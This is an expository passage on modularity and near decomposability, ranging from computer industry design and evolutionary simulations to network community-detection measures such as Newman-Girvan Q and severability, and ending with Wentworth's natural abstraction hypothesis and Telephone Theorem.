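Baldwin and Clark's main historical case was IBM's System/360, a family of computers with compatible processors. Other companies could build disk drives and similar devices for it without IBM's permission, because these could attach at the points IBM had designed for its own devices. By 1980 more than 200 new firms had entered the computer industry, and four fifths of them made modules instead of complete systems. Baldwin and Clark concluded that the new design had changed the industry. The sequence of events fits their conclusion, but the evidence comes from one industry, chosen partly because its products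 were known to be modular.

### How far a change spreads

Baldwin and Clark used a *design structure matrix* to find the modules in a real product. It has a row and a column for every component or task, and a mark wherever one depends on another. With the rows and columns in a suitable order, modules appear as blocks along the diagonal, as in Simon and Ando's matrices. Filling in the matrix can take a lot of work, because often only the people who do each task know what it depends on. It is easier for software, because the source code shows which files use which others.

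MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2005), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, used such matrices to compare the Linux operating system with the web browser Mozilla. They measured *propagation cost*, the average share of files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through other files. Take six files in a row, each of which uses the one before it. A change to file 1 can affect all six, a change to file 2 can affect five, and so on. Counting each file's effect on itself, this makes 21 of 36 possible effects, a propagation cost of 58 percent. If a programmer removes the dependency between files 3 and 4, the share falls to 33 percent. If the programmer instead makes file 1 use file 6, the row becomes a loop and the share rises to 100 percent. Adding or removing a single dependency can therefore change propagation cost a great deal.

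Volunteers developed Linux as an open-source project, while Mozilla began as a company's proprietary product. The first version of Mozilla was less modular than Linux. Its developers then redesigned it to be more modular, and the new version was more modular than both its predecessor and Linux. MacCormack and colleagues call their results exploratory, and two products are too few to show that open-source development leads to modular designs. The redesign is stronger evidence because it compares one product before and after a deliberate change. It shows that people can divide a tightly connected design into modules without anything like evolution.

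Propagation cost measures structure and treats all dependencies alike. In a nearly decomposable system, an effect that passes through two weak links of strength 0.01 arrives with a strength of about 0.0001, which an analyst can usually ignore. Propagation cost counts it in full. This makes sense for software, where a tiny change in one file can stop another from working, but the measure therefore can't be used to check the conditions of the 1961 theorem.

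### Simon's second argument from evolution

In *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, Simon (2002) gave a reason for weak links, which the watchmaker parable had not done. He thought all multicelled organisms are nearly decomposable. He argued that under the usual conditions of mutation and natural selection, nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness faster than others.

Suppose an animal has ten organs, and one mutation in ten improves the organ it affects. The mutation may also upset each of the other nine organs, and any such upset outweighs the gain. If the organs are strongly coupled and the probability of upsetting each one is one half, only one mutation in 5,120 is useful. If they are weakly coupled and the probability is 1 percent, about one in 11 is useful. The numbers are invented, but they show why weak coupling can be a large advantage. Weakly coupled organs resemble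 the clicking dials on Simon's safe, because selection can improve one organ without having to reset the others.

Biologists were interested in near decomposability by then. The programme of a workshop at the KLI, an Austrian research institute, lists a talk by Simon on the subject beside talks by Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg on how modularity evolves. But an abstract in ISHPSSB (2001), the conference programme of a society for the history and philosophy of biology, describes simulations that cast doubt on Simon's claim. When selection acted on many genes at once, even apparently unrelated elements became tied together across the whole organism. This could happen, for example, because an animal lives or dies as a whole, so a mutation that improves the kidney disappears if it arises in an animal with a bad heart.

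A second difficulty is that selection favours animals that do well now, while the ability to adapt quickly helps only later. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, point out that selection for adaptability is at best indirect and may be too weak to explain how modular living things are. This selection also can't begin until there is enough modularity to speed up adaptation. Simon's argument may explain why modular lineages spread once they exist, but not how they arise.

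### Goals that change but share their parts

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed an answer in 2005. They simulated the evolution of networks on a computer, where more successful networks left more copies, with random mutations. One task used an artificial retina with eight pixels, either half of which could show an "object", one of a set of patterns. One goal was to report whether both halves showed an object, and another was to report whether at least one did. Both goals require the network to recognise objects on each side, and differ only in how the network combines the two answers.

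Networks that evolved under a fixed goal were not modular and adapted slowly to new goals. When Kashtan and Alon kept switching between goals made of the same subgoals, the networks became modular and adapted quickly. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later used a model simple enough to solve exactly to suggest a mechanism for the faster evolution.

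A network with two inputs and two outputs can show how switching between goals can produce separate parts. Let the first output be $a x_1 + b x_2$. Under goal A, inputs of (1, 1) should give outputs of (1, 1), so any $a$ and $b$ that add up to 1 will work. Suppose evolution has settled on $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.7$. The environment then switches to goal B, under which inputs of (1, −1) should give outputs of (1, −1). The first output is now −0.4 instead of 1. The smallest change that corrects it leads to $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the first output no longer depends on the second input. This solution also satisfies goal A, so $a$ and $b$ need no further changes however often the goals switch. By the same reasoning, the second output comes to depend only on the second input.

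The goals must share parts as well as change. If goal B instead required outputs of (0, 0), the only solution that satisfied both goals would be $a = b = 0.5$, and each output would depend on both inputs.

Even goals that share parts don't always produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated hosts and parasites with alternating targets. Modularity didn't increase for any choice of parameters, even in a variant where only half of the target changed. Modularity did increase in an earlier model of gene networks, but that model differed in how it represented the strength of gene interactions and in whether the targets came one after another or together. The effect therefore seems to depend on details of the model that have little to do with the goals.

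In nature, bacteria whose environments change more often tend to have more modular metabolic networks, which fits Kashtan and Alon's explanation. But Clune and colleagues note that nobody knows how many natural environments change in this modular way, or whether they change often enough to produce modularity.

### Connections that cost something

Clune and colleagues tested a different explanation, that modules might be a side effect of natural selection for fewer and shorter connections. Every connection in a nervous system takes material to build and energy to run, and a long one delays signals. Neuroscientists, including Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899, had already suggested this explanation.

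They used the same retina task and kept the goal fixed, so the network always had to report whether there was an object on both sides. Each network had eight inputs, up to 14 nodes in three middle layers, and one output, and it had to classify all 256 possible patterns. In one treatment, only correct answers counted. In the other, the total squared length of the connections also counted, but in only a quarter of the comparisons, to give performance more weight. Each treatment had 50 trials, and in each trial 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations.

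The modularity score Q in the table is the share of connections that lie inside groups minus the share expected by chance. The last two rows come from additional trials, in which perfect networks had to adapt to the other goal.

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Trials with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
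| Trials with nodes that solve each side perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

Networks performed better when selection also penalised connections, which Clune and colleagues attribute partly to there being fewer connections to adjust. They also searched for the best network at each combination of connection penalty and modularity. Networks with perfect performance existed throughout the range, so selection for performance alone does not favour modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest penalties were all highly modular, and the penalty pushed evolution towards them.

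Several checks support this. A cost on the number of connections, regardless of length, had a similar effect. When the researchers shuffled the positions of the inputs, so that the left and right pixels were no longer on separate sides, Q was still 0.35. Mutations that removed connections ten times as often as they added them did not have the effect. Replacing the cost with a random number did not have it either, so adding just any second criterion isn't enough. Another research group then found that a connection cost also leads to modules in the design of computer chips.

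The table also shows that modules can have few connections between them without having separate functions. The left and right inputs fell into different modules in 56 percent of trials, but only 39 percent had nodes that solved each side perfectly. Clune and colleagues also tried a task with no separate subproblems, in which the network had to report whether any four pixels were on. The connection cost raised Q there too, although less than in the original task, so connections can form clusters even when the task doesn't divide into parts. None of these networks can be nearly decomposable in Simon and Ando's sense, because signals pass through the layers once and stop, leaving no disturbances to fade at fast and slow rates.

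### Rival causes, and how they combine

Kashtan and Alon argue that networks become modular because the environment keeps changing and modules help them keep up, whereas Clune and colleagues argue that modularity can evolve even in a constant environment, with the ability to adapt as a by-product. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* similarly divides the explanations in the literature into those that give modularity an advantage of its own and those that treat it as a side effect. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* states that Clune and colleagues challenged the sole focus on selection as the origin of modularity. This is slightly misleading, since a connection cost also works through selection, though it selects for something other than modularity.

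When Clune and colleagues combined a connection cost with changing goals, the networks became more modular than with either alone. With a connection cost, networks were modular even when goals changed too slowly for switching to have much effect. They suggest that selection to reduce connection costs could produce the first modules, and that selection for adaptability could then strengthen them. This would explain how the advantage Simon described gets started.

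Later research mostly supports such a combination of causes, although a cost isn't always one of them. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* describes having few connections as strengthening the effect of other causes. In its simulations, selection favoured one pattern of gene activity for 2,000 generations and then two patterns for 8,000 more. Modularity rose after the second pattern was added, and it rose more in networks with fewer connections. More frequent disturbances to the networks' starting state had a similar effect, perhaps because they exposed harmful links between modules that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

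Mutation can make networks sparse even when selection does not penalize connections. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that add a random number to the strength of an interaction with mutations that multiply it by one. If a connection has a strength of 0.001, adding or subtracting 0.1 means it is no longer weak, but changing it by 10 percent keeps it between 0.0009 and 0.0011. Networks with multiplicative mutations therefore accumulate many connections that are almost zero. They also form modules if their goals are modular, meaning that certain inputs affect only certain outputs, while networks with additive mutations do not form modules. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) quotes a similar view that modularity seems to need both a bias in mutation and selection that reinforces it.

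These mechanisms are compatible, but how much each has contributed in nature remains unsettled, and the answer may differ between kinds of network. The evidence for connection costs is strongest in blood vessels and nervous systems. For genes and proteins, such costs are mostly conjectural. One conjecture is that a protein runs out of surface to which others can bind, which resembles Simon's 1962 idea that parts use up their capacity for strong bonds.

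In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), a connection cost led to networks that had Simon's other property, hierarchy, as well as modularity. When the experimenters selected for networks that were hierarchical but not modular, these still adapted more easily. Hierarchy and modularity usually occurred together, but they could vary independently, as Parnas had noticed in programs.

### Networks that learn

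Engineers usually train neural networks rather than evolve them, adjusting the strengths of the connections in small steps to reduce the network's errors on examples. Early experiments on whether training favours modules gave mixed results. In 1992 Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan found more modularity when a network was trained to keep its connections short as well as to perform well. In 2001 John Bullinaria reported that this result did not carry over to other learning methods.

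A small network shows why training can easily miss a modular solution. Suppose two outputs should copy two inputs, with two units in between. In the modular solution, each input connects to its own unit and each unit to its own output, with four connections of strength 1. But the units can also mix the inputs:

$$h_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt2}, \quad h_2 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad y_1 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt2} = x_1, \quad y_2 = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt2} = x_2.$$

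The second network has eight connections, each with a strength of about 0.71, and also makes no errors. Training that minimises only errors therefore favours neither network. Engineers commonly add a penalty on the sum of the squared strengths, but this sum is 4 for both networks. A penalty on the number of connections favours the first network (4 against 8), as does a penalty on the sum of the absolute strengths (4 against about 5.7). Which network training favours therefore depends on the penalty the engineer chooses. Most practical networks also apply a nonlinear step at each unit, which may favour some mixtures over others, so their squared penalties need not be exactly equal.

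Removing the first unit from the modular network breaks only the first output, but removing it from the mixed network breaks both. The mixed network still has separate functions, but each is carried out by a combination of units, much as the observer with the odd instruments had to combine readings to get the mean temperature of a room. We would miss these functions if we examined the units one at a time.

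*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) found that dividing a network into modules does not, in general, guarantee that the modules will take on different functions. The study trained artificial networks that were divided into modules from the start. The modules specialised only when the features of the environment could be meaningfully separated, and were more likely to do so when the network's resources were tightly limited. Their specialisation also changed over time, depending on when and how much information passed between them.

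These conditions resemble those in the evolution experiments: a task with separable parts, and a shortage that penalizes unnecessary connections. The networks were small and simple, so the result is more a reason for caution about inferring function from structure than a prediction about large trained networks. Someone who finds dense clusters of connections in such a network still has to disable them one at a time and see which abilities are lost. To call the network nearly decomposable, they would also need a version whose activity continues over time, to measure whether each cluster settles before the others affect it.

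## 2004 to 2026: measuring how decomposable a system is

Ando and Simon's theorem takes the groups as given. For a real network, an analyst often has only a list of parts and the strengths of their interactions, and must first find the groups and then judge whether they are separate enough. Since 2004, researchers have developed many methods for finding groups but have given less attention to judging their separation. The most popular score for a division into groups doesn't measure near decomposability.

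### Counting slow rates

The theorem itself suggests one method. Each weakly linked group adds one slow pattern, so a system with $N$ groups has $N$ slow decay rates, counting the rate of zero, and then a jump. With the rates in increasing order, $r_1 = 0, r_2, r_3, \dots$, the spectral gap for $N$ groups is

$$g_N = \frac{r_{N+1}}{r_N}.$$

An analyst who doesn't know $N$ can calculate this ratio for every $N$ from 2 upwards and look for a value much larger than the rest. In the four-cubicle building at ε = 0.01, $g_2$ is 201 and $g_3$ is 1.005, which suggests two groups. The slow pattern, (1, 0.99, −0.99, −1), shows which cubicles belong together, because members of the same group have nearly equal values.

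A wide gap does not prove that a system has groups. The tank and pump had a gap of 98 when the lag was 0.01, but they are just two variables with no groups. Calculating the rates also requires data on every link in the system.

### Newman and Girvan's score

Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, looked for the links that join groups to each other. If only a few links join two groups, every path between them must use one of those links. Their recommended method finds the shortest path between every pair of nodes, counts how many paths use each link, and removes the busiest link. It then recounts, because the shortest paths may have changed, and repeats until no links are left. In the four-cubicle building, four of the six shortest paths use the link across the dividing wall and only three use each link inside a room, so the method removes the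 link across the wall first. But the basic method ignores the strength of links, so it would divide the building in the same place at ε = 1, when there is effectively no wall.

The procedure always ends with every node on its own, so Newman and Girvan needed a score to tell them where to stop. Let $e_{ii}$ be the share of all links that lie inside group $i$, and $a_i$ the share of all link ends that belong to its members. If links joined nodes at random, about $a_i^2$ of them would fall inside the group. The modularity score is the excess over this, added up over the groups:

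$$Q = \sum_i \left(e_{ii} - a_i^2\right).$$

This $Q$ is a single number, unrelated to the transition matrix $Q$ of the 1961 theorem. It is zero if the groups contain no more links than expected by chance, and it approaches 1 when there are many groups with almost no links between them. Newman and Girvan found values between about 0.3 and 0.7 in networks with clear groups.

One of their tests used a karate club that the anthropologist Wayne Zachary had observed in the early 1970s. During his study the club split in two after a dispute about fees. The method used the friendships before the split to predict which side each member would join. It made one mistake, and Q was about 0.4. A version based on random walks made no mistakes, but the correct division into two was not a peak of Q, so someone who didn't know the outcome might have chosen a different division.

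Later algorithms search directly for the division with the highest Q. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, write that Q is now the basis of the most popular methods for grouping real data, including Louvain and Leiden.

### A high score without weak links

Q also works for links of different strengths, if we add up strengths instead of counting links. In the four-cubicle building, the total strength is $2 + \varepsilon$, of which 2 lies inside the rooms, and each room has half of the link ends. Therefore

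$$Q = \frac{2}{2+\varepsilon} - \frac12.$$

When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the spectral gap rises from about 200 to about 20,000, and the short-run equilibrium lasts a hundred times as long. Q rises only from 0.495 to 0.49995, because its upper limit for a division into $k$ groups is $1 - 1/k$, or 0.5 for two groups. The difference between Q and this limit does shrink in proportion to ε, but few people who report Q would notice such a small change.

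If the uniform rod of 100 cells is cut into ten equal blocks, 90 of its 99 links are inside blocks and the $a_i^2$ add up to 0.100, so Q is 0.909 − 0.100 = 0.81. That is far higher than any two-room building can reach, even though the rod has no weak links and a gap of only 1.2. A high Q therefore does not show that a system is nearly decomposable.

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, worked out why this happens. If $S$ nodes form a ring and we cut it into $r$ equal groups, then

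$$Q = 1 - \frac{r}{S} - \frac1r,$$

which is highest at $r = \sqrt S$, where it equals $1 - 2/\sqrt S$. For 100 nodes this means ten groups and a score of 0.8. For 10,000 it means 100 groups and a score of 0.98. The number of groups reflects only the length of the ring, and a longer ring scores higher without being any easier to take apart.

Moving the borders hardly changes the score either. Each of the rod's nine borders can stay where it is or move one cell left or right, and all 19,683 resulting divisions score above 0.80. Real networks have the same problem. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (2009) reports that Q typically has no clear maximum and that the number of high-scoring divisions grows exponentially. In three metabolic networks, such divisions differed even in which nodes made up the largest groups.

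Q can also be nearly zero for a nearly decomposable system. With boxes stacked between cubicles 1 and 2, the building at ε = 0.01 divides into three groups (cubicle 1, cubicle 2 and the second room), with a spectral gap of about 72. But this division has a Q of only 0.009, because almost all the link strength is in the second room and would be expected there by chance. Merging cubicles 1 and 2 raises Q to 0.019, even though their temperatures take far longer to even out than those in the second room.

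### Random networks and hidden groups

Even a random network can have a high Q. Guimerà and colleagues considered 200 nodes, with each pair linked with a probability of 0.02. A typical division into seven equal groups has about eight links inside each group. But there are so many possible divisions that one of them usually has about 36 links inside each group, which gives a Q of about 0.49. This is above the 0.3 or 0.4 that a common rule of thumb treats as a sign of real groups.

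Mathematicians have since proved how the Q of a random network depends on its number of links. McDiarmid and Skerman explain that Q is close to 1 for large random networks with at most about one link per node. As links are added, Q falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the average number per node. With an average of 100 links per node, it almost certainly stays below 0.31. Guimerà and colleagues' approximate formula gives a somewhat faster fall. Sparse networks therefore score higher by chance, and part of the increase in Q that Clune and colleagues found may have occurred simply because their penalty on connections left fewer of them. They also counted the networks with nodes that solved each side of the task, and that count does not depend on Q.

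Guimerà and colleagues recommend comparing every score with the scores of random networks of the same kind. Comparing it with a random division of the same network is not enough. McDiarmid and Skerman show that a random division scores below zero on average, so almost any search would seem to have found structure.

The other well-known fault is the *resolution limit*. *Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) demonstrated it with a ring of 30 groups. Each group has five nodes, all linked to one another, and a single link connects it to the next group. There are 330 links, and the obvious division into 30 groups has a Q of 0.876. Merging neighbouring groups in pairs puts 15 more links inside groups, which adds 15/330, or 0.045, to Q. It also raises the share expected by chance from 1/30 to 1/15, which subtracts only 0.033. Q rises to 0.888, so an algorithm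 that maximises Q will choose the pairs over the original groups.

With 20 groups in the ring, the same calculation favours keeping them separate. Adding ten more groups would therefore change how it divides the original 20, even though those groups would be almost unchanged.

If a network has $L$ links, maximising Q can merge two groups with fewer than about $\sqrt{L/2}$ internal links each, even when only one link joins them. When groups share more links, it can merge much larger ones. Fortunato and Barthélemy took the best divisions of five real networks and searched again inside each group. The 9 groups in a network of yeast genes split into 57, and the 4 in the nervous system of *C. elegans* split into 15. They caution that this second search ignores the links between the original groups and may not find the right subgroups. Still, the four groups found in the worm by maximising Q may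 reflect the size of the network as much as its structure.

### Staying and mixing

For a group to be useful in Ando and Simon's sense, a disturbance inside it must spread through the group before much of it leaks out. *Severability*, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures both the spread and the leakage. It is defined using a walker who moves randomly between states with the transition probabilities of a Markov chain. Let $C$ be a group of $k$ states, and let $B$ be the block of the transition matrix that contains only moves within $C$.

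*Retention* is the probability that a walker who starts at a random place in the group has not left it by time $t$:

$$\rho(C,t) = \frac1k \sum_{i,j} (B^t)_{ij}.$$

*Mixing* measures how far such a walker has forgotten the starting point. Let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that a walker who started at $i$ and never left the group is now at $j$, and let $\bar q_j$ be the average of this over all starting points. Then

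$$\mu(C,t) = 1 - \frac1k \sum_i \frac12 \sum_j \left|\,\bar q_j - q_{ij}\right|.$$

Severability is the average of the two:

$$\sigma(C,t) = \frac{\rho(C,t) + \mu(C,t)}{2}.$$

Retention and mixing both lie between 0 and 1. Over time, retention falls while mixing generally increases, so the severability of a good group rises to a peak and then falls.

In the four-cubicle building, let the walker move between cubicles at the rates at which they exchange heat. For weak coupling, the severability of a room is approximately

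$$\sigma(t) \approx \tfrac12\left(e^{-\varepsilon t/2} + 1 - \tfrac12 e^{-2t}\right).$$

The first term falls slowly because the walker is beside the dividing wall only half the time, and the last term vanishes quickly because the cubicles mix at rate 2. At ε = 0.01 the peak is 0.992, reached after about two minutes and 40 seconds. The next table compares all three measures. Its last row is for the same rod with the nine links between blocks weakened from 1 to 0.01.

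| System | Spectral gap | Q | Peak severability of one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, ε = 1 | 3.4 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Building, ε = 0.1 | 21 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Building, ε = 0.01 | 201 | 0.495 | 0.992 |
| Building, ε = 0.0001 | about 20,000 | 0.49995 | 0.9999 |
| Uniform rod, ten blocks | 1.2 | 0.81 | about 0.70 |
| Rod with weak borders | about 25 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Weakening the rod's borders a hundredfold raises Q by a tenth, but it increases the gap by a factor of about 20 and raises severability from mediocre to good. In the uniform rod, a walker has a 36 percent chance of leaving the block before it is even moderately well mixed.

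Severability also detects the failure that Courtois's procedure missed. In the first four-state chain, the block of states 1 and 2 reaches a severability of 0.989 after four steps, but in the slow version severability never exceeds its starting value of 0.75.

The average depends on the size of the group, though, even before anything has moved. At that point retention is 1 and the mixing of a two-state group is 0.5 by definition, so the average starts at 0.75. For a group of ten states it starts at 0.55. Comparing the scores of groups of very different sizes is therefore misleading. A middling score may also mean that the walker never mixes, that it soon escapes, or a bit of both, so anyone who uses the measure should look at retention and mixing separately as well.

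### A theorem for one group at a time

Applying the 1961 theorem requires knowledge of the whole system, but Yu and colleagues proved a local version that needs only one group. Write $u(t)$ for the probability that flows into the group from outside. Inside the group,

$$x(t+1) = x(t)\,B + u(t).$$

Choose any time $T$. The theorem has two parts:

- Up to time $T$ after an inflow, we can ignore what the group sends back to the rest of the system. The error is of order $1 - \sigma(T)$.
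- At all times, we can replace the group with a single number $X$ that follows
$$X(t+1) = \lambda X(t) + u(t)\,b,$$
where λ is the largest eigenvalue of $B$ and $b$ is a fixed set of weights. The error in what the group sends out is of order $1 - \sigma(T)$ times the largest inflow.

The constants implied by "of order" may depend on the number of states in the group, but not on the individual transition probabilities. The best $T$ is the time when severability peaks. If all groups have high severability at a common time, the original theorem follows.

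An example based on theirs shows what the local version adds. Suppose one pair of states exchanges probability at a rate of 0.1 per step and leaks at 0.001, while another pair exchanges at 0.00001 and leaks at 0.0000001. The first pair is a good group from roughly ten to a thousand steps, and the second from about a hundred thousand to ten million. These periods don't overlap, so there is no common $T$ and the original theorem doesn't apply. The local theorem still lets us replace either pair with one number.

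Because the measure is local, a search can start from a single node and add or swap neighbours as long as severability improves. Groups may overlap, and some nodes may belong to none. In a network of word associations, Yu and colleagues found five groups that contain "nature", each for a different use of the word. Severability also finds groups with few internal links. In a ring made of smaller rings, it picked out the small rings, whereas maximising Q returned only arcs of them. The user must choose a time $t$ and a maximum group size, and the search may miss the best group.

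### The power-grid test

The most direct test is to collapse a group and check whether the rest of the system still behaves the same way. Yu and colleagues used a standard model of an electric power network, in which every node has a voltage that oscillates at about 50 or 60 hertz, and nodes pull their neighbours into step. The pull depends on the sine of the phase difference, so the model is nonlinear. They looked for groups using a simple linear random walk, which approximates the network when it is nearly in step, and then checked the result in the full nonlinear model.

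The network consists of three copies of a 24-node grid, joined by a few extra links and one extra node. At $t = 64$, the search found three groups that correspond to the copies, with severabilities of 0.753, 0.753 and 0.807. Yu and colleagues also cut the network arbitrarily into two connected parts, which had severabilities of 0.611 and 0.646. They then simulated the network with one group or part replaced by a single node. Replacing one of the three groups left the other nodes behaving much as they did in the full model, but replacing an arbitrary part made the simulation very inaccurate.

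This is better evidence than a high score, because it tests whether an aggregate can stand in for its parts. But the test was fairly easy. Anyone who knew how the network had been built could have named the groups, and older methods that use the whole network had already found them. The arbitrary division had two parts instead of three, so the collapsed part was probably larger, which by itself would make the simulation worse. The starting phases were equal within each group, so the groups had in effect already settled. Yu and colleagues show the comparison as curves and don't quantify the error.

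The scores are not especially high. With $1 - \sigma$ at 0.2 or more and multiplied by an unknown constant, the theorem guarantees very little here, so the case for the three groups depends on the simulations. A severability of 0.75 is also close to the 0.70 of an arbitrary block in the uniform rod. There seems to be no threshold that separates real groups from arbitrary ones in every system. Checking whether the same group remains the best choice over a wide range of times is more informative than looking at its score.

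### Sorting links by strength

*Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (Yang, 2025) groups the nodes of a network by following Simon's account of how hierarchies form. It sorts the links into classes from strongest to weakest. Nodes that the strongest links connect, directly or through one another, form the first groups. Each group then becomes a single node, and the next class of links joins these nodes into larger groups. This repeats until everything is connected. The procedure imitates the way atoms use up their strong bonds before weaker bonds join the resulting molecules.

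Yang applied the method to 139 industries in the Chinese province of Guangdong. Yang measured the strength of a link as the amount one industry needs from another per unit of output. After several trials, Yang set the boundaries between five classes of link strength at 0.3, 0.19, 0.1 and 0.06. The strongest links produced 12 groups with 41 industries in all, and the other industries joined at later stages.

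The example then traces the effects of a 10 percent rise in the price of farm products. Within the first group of seven industries, prices rise by 4.47 percent on average. This average acts on the next larger group, whose prices rise by 2.51 percent. At the next level the average is 0.124 percent, and the calculation stops there because it excludes increases below 0.1 percent in a single round. The price rise affects only 18 of the 139 industries, including agriculture.

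The method is simple and keeps the individual links visible, so an official can read off which industries a price rise will hit first. But it doesn't measure near decomposability. It gives no score and no limit on the error, and it produces a hierarchy for any connected network with links of different strengths. In the four-cubicle building, a boundary anywhere between ε and 1 gives the same two rooms, whether ε is 0.01 or 0.9. In the Guangdong example, each boundary is less than twice the next, whereas the building needed a much larger difference before one temperature per room was a good forecast.

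Two other choices conflict with the theorem. Yang represents a group's influence on an outside industry by the strongest single link, although many weak links can add up to a strong influence. Yang also treats all industries connected by strong links as one group, however long the chain. If every link in the uniform rod counted as strong, the entire rod would be one group, even though the rod takes many hours to settle.

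Yang acknowledges that choosing the classes is somewhat subjective, and recommends the method more for practical problems than for scientific discovery. Yang also states that no earlier research had dealt with the short-run and long-run behaviour of nearly decomposable networks, which overlooks the work of Yu and colleagues. Yang plans to compare the results with real price changes but has not yet done so. A simpler check, already possible, is to have a computer solve for all the price changes at once from the same table of 139 industries, without groups. The difference between the two answers would show how much accuracy the method loses by using the hierarchy.

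## 2021 to 2026: the natural abstraction argument

Sorting links, like the earlier methods, starts from how strongly the parts of a system interact. In 2021 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, started instead from what information about a system reaches the rest of the world. A small steel gear contains about $10^{24}$ vibrating atoms, but the other gears in the gearbox respond only to how it turns. Wentworth thinks a system can be summarized this briefly because of locality, since almost all the detail disappears as influence passes from neighbour to neighbour.

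### Three claims

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system contains everything about it that matters far away.
- *Convergence*: many kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same summaries.
- *Human-compatibility*: these are the summaries that people use in everyday thought and language.

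Wentworth's interest in this comes from AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want. People care about things like trees and other people, which are hard to define in terms of atoms. If AI systems learned the same concepts on their own, engineers could look for these concepts inside a system and use them to specify goals. Engineers would still have to tell "good" apart from "looks good to people", since both may be natural summaries.

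In a set of slides, Wentworth argues that something like abstractability must often be true for science to work as it does. Billions of things could affect how fast a sled goes down a hill, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets nearly the same speed every time.

Language offers some support for shared concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that small children learn a new word from a handful of examples. If each example only tells the child whether the word applies to one object, five examples can single out one meaning from at most 32. The child must therefore have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. But this is evidence about humans, who have similar brains and senses.

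People's concepts also differ. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency harbour, even though it sometimes did not exist. The navigators had just as much trouble understanding Western maps. Another commenter therefore separates the claim that useful summaries exist from the stronger claim that only one natural set of them exists.

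Wentworth replies that minds need not all use the same concepts. People on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claims only that natural concepts are roughly discrete, so two people who both have a concept of snow will not have slightly different ones. This makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a missing concept no longer counts against it. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the claim that different systems will converge. Someone who wants to test convergence has to say in advance which minds should share which concepts.

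An early simulation tested only abstractability, using a network with randomly chosen links in which each node was a weighted sum of its inputs plus noise. The information shared by two distant regions of 110 nodes each had only about three to ten dimensions, depending on the counting method. When the researcher compared one region with a different distant one, two of three dimensions stayed the same. The result fits the hypothesis, but the simulation could not test whether the summaries match human ones, because nobody has everyday concepts for parts of a random network.

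### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth named his main early result, the Telephone Theorem, after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. The theorem uses Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that separate two regions, so that once we know the blanket, learning about one region gives us no more information about the other. We can wrap one blanket around a region, a second around the first, and so on, and call them $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$ These can be successive layers of metal in a gear, or the states of a system at successive moments. For a gas in a sealed box, $M_n$ can be the state of every molecule at the $n$th second.

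Everything that $M_{n+1}$ reveals about $M_1$ has come through $M_n$, so the information about the start can only fall or stay level:

$$I(M_1; M_{n+1}) \le I(M_1; M_n).$$

Mutual information never rises from one step to the next and cannot fall below zero, so it must level off, and the loss at each step eventually becomes as small as we like.

Suppose a step loses nothing. Someone who knows both $M_n$ and $M_{n+1}$ can then forget either one and still make the same estimate of $M_1$. If $f_n(M_n)$ is the estimate based on $M_n$, in the form of a probability for every possible starting state, then

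$$f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}).$$

A quantity that passes unchanged from one blanket to the next carries whatever information survives in the limit. Wentworth calls this a *deterministic constraint*.

Suppose the sealed box holds either one gram of gas or two, and a marked molecule starts in either the left half or the right, with all the possibilities equally likely. Each second, the molecule has a 1 percent chance of changing sides. The table shows how many bits of information a later snapshot contains about the mass of the gas and about the molecule's starting side.

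| Seconds later | Amount of gas | Side of the marked molecule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 1 | practically 0 | 1.00 |

The total levels off at one bit, which gives the amount of gas. In a real sealed gas, the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same while collisions scramble everything else. Physicists describe the gas with these variables, or with the equivalent temperature, density and pressure.

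The example treats the molecule's movements as random. In a deterministic gas, each snapshot would determine all the earlier ones, so no information would disappear. The argument therefore depends on some source of uncertainty. Wentworth discussed this in an interview on episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), and it remains an open assumption.

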